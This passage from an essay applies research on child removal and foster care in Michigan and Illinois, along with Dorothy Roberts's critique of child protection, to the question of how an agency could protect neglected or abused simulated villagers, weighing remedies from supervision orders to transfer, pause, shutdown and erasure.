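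Only about 5 percent of the investigated children in Michigan were borderline in this sense. Neither state's results show how removal affects children in such obvious danger that every investigator would remove them. The floods are a similarly clear case, because if officials prove that the man drowned four hundred people for amusement, inspectors are unlikely to disagree about whether he should keep control of the inhabitants. The studies are more relevant to a games company whose villagers go hungry every winter because nobody has fixed a bug in the harvest.

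### What reports and visits achieve

Most children who come to an agency's attention never enter foster care, so it matters whether the earlier steps help. The Michigan data partly support the studies Chomanski cites, in which investigations did not benefit children. Gross and Baron distinguished the effects of removal from those of milder measures, such as referring a family to a food pantry or sending a parent to counselling while the child stayed at home. Neither these measures nor an official finding of abuse or neglect made much difference to children who were not removed. Gross and Baron also cite Marie-Pascale Grimon, who found that opening a case without removing the child temporarily increased mothers' use of mental-health and drug treatment but did not change how often they got into trouble with the law.

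On removal, though, the Michigan evidence goes against Chomanski. It also leaves a gap in his argument, because officials had investigated every child in the study, so it compares investigation followed by removal with investigation alone. Some parents who kept their children may have behaved better because a caseworker had visited and might return. Gross and Baron suggest this could be why foster children were no safer than the others in the first year.

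Mandatory reporting is harder to evaluate. It certainly produces reports, but it may still do little for children if most of those reports lead to a visit that changes nothing. According to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*, professionals made over 70 percent of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023, and more than half of those came from police and school staff. Referrals fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic kept children away from the adults who usually report.

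Texas and Arkansas recently made reporting harder by banning anonymous calls to their hotlines. Child Welfare Monitor records that referrals then fell by about 6 percent in Texas and 10 percent in Arkansas. It is unclear from these totals whether the bans deterred malicious callers, such as spiteful ex-husbands, or sincere ones, such as frightened neighbours. For simulated worlds, anonymous reporting would probably be worth allowing at first. A repair technician who sees a flooded village on a customer's screen may be the only outsider who ever sees it, and she could lose business if she had to give her name.

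### Whose homes officials enter

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts argues in *Torn Apart* (2022) that American child protection is a way of policing families, and that it harms Black families most. In her view, agencies mistake poverty for neglect and then break up families that money or housing would have helped. She wants to abolish the system and support families directly.

About 53 percent of Black children go through a child protection investigation before they turn 18, compared with 37.4 percent of all children. Up to 10 percent of Black children and 15 percent of Native American children enter foster care at some point, compared with 6 percent overall. Nearly two-thirds of confirmed victims suffered neglect, which is much easier to confuse with poverty than physical abuse is. Doyle's Chicago data suggest that income does not explain the whole racial gap. All the families in the data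 had received welfare, but Black children were still about 11 percentage points more likely than white children to enter foster care, after he adjusted for age, sex, the type of allegation and who had made it. The records did not measure how badly the children had been hurt, however, so part of the gap could reflect differences that Doyle couldn't see.

Defenders of the system reply that Black children may face more danger at home, partly because they are more likely to be poor, and that an agency that ignored this would fail them. Child Welfare Monitor argues that views like Roberts's have led states to discourage reports and make neglect harder to prove. Agencies accepted 57.6 percent of referrals in 2017 and 47.1 percent in 2024. If foster care helps children in borderline cases, as it seems to have done in Michigan, then leaving more Black children at home to equalise the numbers would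 not help them.

This reply depends on the quality of the foster care. In Illinois, where removal seems to have done harm, non-white children fared about as badly as the whole sample, and officials were removing Black children more often. Roberts can also point out that there are other ways to spend the money. Finkelhor and colleagues cite a study linking the expansion of Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to declines in physical abuse and neglect.

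The owners of simulated villagers differ in race and wealth, though the villagers themselves may have no race that an inspector would recognise. Staff at a hosting company would see a student who rents space there, but not a millionaire who has her own data centre. The student's villagers might also be cold and hungry because she can't afford to run the full simulation. An agency that seized her village for neglect would make the mistake Roberts describes, since paying part of her electricity bill might cost less and let the villagers stay with her.

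### What an agency could do for the village

Once officials have decided to act, they have more choices than a family court does. The table compares these choices with the nearest remedies for a child.

| Remedy for the village | Nearest remedy for a child | Can a court reverse it? | Likely harm to the inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to change conditions | Supervision of the family at home | Yes, at once | Little, unless the owner secretly disobeys |
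| New keeper on the same machine | A guardian, ideally one the child knows | Yes, but not what the keeper has done meanwhile | Depends on the keeper |
| Transfer to another host | Foster care | Usually, if the host makes no changes | Little if everyone goes together, severe if they don't |
| Pause | None | Yes, while the data survive | None that they feel, though anyone with ties outside loses time |
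| Shutdown with a saved copy | None | Only if somebody will run it again | The loss of their whole future if nobody does |
| Erasure of every copy | None | No | Death, on most views |

In Michigan, helping families without removing the children achieved little, which suggests that ordering an owner to change a simulation's conditions would also be weak. But counselling works only if the parent changes, whereas a tamper-resistant machine of the kind Sandberg suggests would stop an owner from flooding the simulated world whatever his character. The order would still fail if he could start a copy elsewhere, so it suits a company with auditors better than a man running a simulation alone.

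Appointing a new keeper is the next mildest step, because the villagers stay where they are. Child-protection agencies are supposed to look for a relative before they turn to strangers, and Gross and Baron report that children who lived with relatives tended to do better, though this is only a correlation. In a simulated village, the closest equivalent to a relative is a volunteer who has talked to the blacksmith for years. Without such a person, a new keeper would have to learn from scratch what the villagers need.

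Transfer raises a difficulty that foster care doesn't, because computers move programs by copying them, which can leave the original behind. If officers copied the village and left the original running, the man could go on flooding people just as real as the ones they had rescued. It would be safer to pause the village, copy it, check that the copy works, and delete the original before either version runs again. Someone who thinks a copy is a different person will still call the deletion a killing. Bostrom and Shulman would not, but a court might want to ask the villagers which view they take before it moves them.

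Moving only some of the villagers would be much worse. The blacksmith might be separated from his family because the new host has room for only fifty people, or because an inspector decides he would be happier in a prosperous town on another system. He would lose his wife, his daughter, his customers and possibly his language on the same day. A foster child can usually visit or telephone her parents, but the blacksmith could do neither if the two systems were incompatible. A rule that villages move whole, except for inhabitants who ask to leave, would prevent most of this harm.

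Shutdown is the remedy most likely to destroy the people it is meant to save. Child protection has no equivalent, because nobody protects a child by ending her life. Animal rescue is an uncomfortable precedent, since shelters sometimes kill healthy dogs that nobody will adopt. An agency with a thousand seized simulated villages and a fixed budget would face similar pressure to shut some down. If it kept saved copies, it could still call the shutdowns reversible long after anyone intended to reverse them.

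If simulated villagers are in agony that nobody knows how to relieve, a pause stops the agony as completely as erasure would, and an engineer might still find the cause later. This is the strongest case for shutdown, but even here erasure helps the villagers more than a pause only if somebody might steal the stored copy and restart it, or if the villagers have said they would rather not wake up. Either could be a good reason in a particular case, but an agency should have to prove it to a court first.

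### What carries over from the children

The results from Illinois and Michigan show that there is no safe default. An agency that leaves borderline families alone would have spared children harm in Illinois but denied them help in Michigan. Simulated worlds would have no safe default either, so an official who can't decide whether to intervene in the hungry village should not assume that doing nothing is the careful choice.

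The quality of the alternative also matters for simulated inhabitants, and this may be the most useful lesson for anyone setting up an agency. Officials should know where a simulated village will go before they seize it. Stability will mean something different, though. A foster child suffers each time she changes homes, but a simulated blacksmith won't notice if his village moves through five data centres in a year. His stability depends on successive keepers running the village consistently, because he will notice if each one changes the length of the winter.

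The main benefit in Michigan carries over only to some owners. Parents there wanted their children back and had the chance to learn how to look after them. A careless games company could likewise repair its harvest and get its village back after an inspection. But lack of training isn't why the man in the spare room floods people, so there is little reason to plan for his reform. The sizes of the effects don't carry over at all. We can't predict the effect on villagers from a fall in Michigan truancy, and even the direction of that effect would be a guess, because removing simulated inhabitants need not separate them from anyone.

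An agency could start collecting its own evidence on the first day. If it assigned cases to inspectors in rotation and recorded what happened to each village, researchers could later repeat Doyle's comparison with simulated inhabitants. Computers would also allow a more precise experiment than any study of children, but no decent agency could run it, because it would have to create inhabitants in order to abandon them. The agency would copy a neglected village, rescue one version, leave the other with its owner, and compare the two versions of each inhabitant ten years later.
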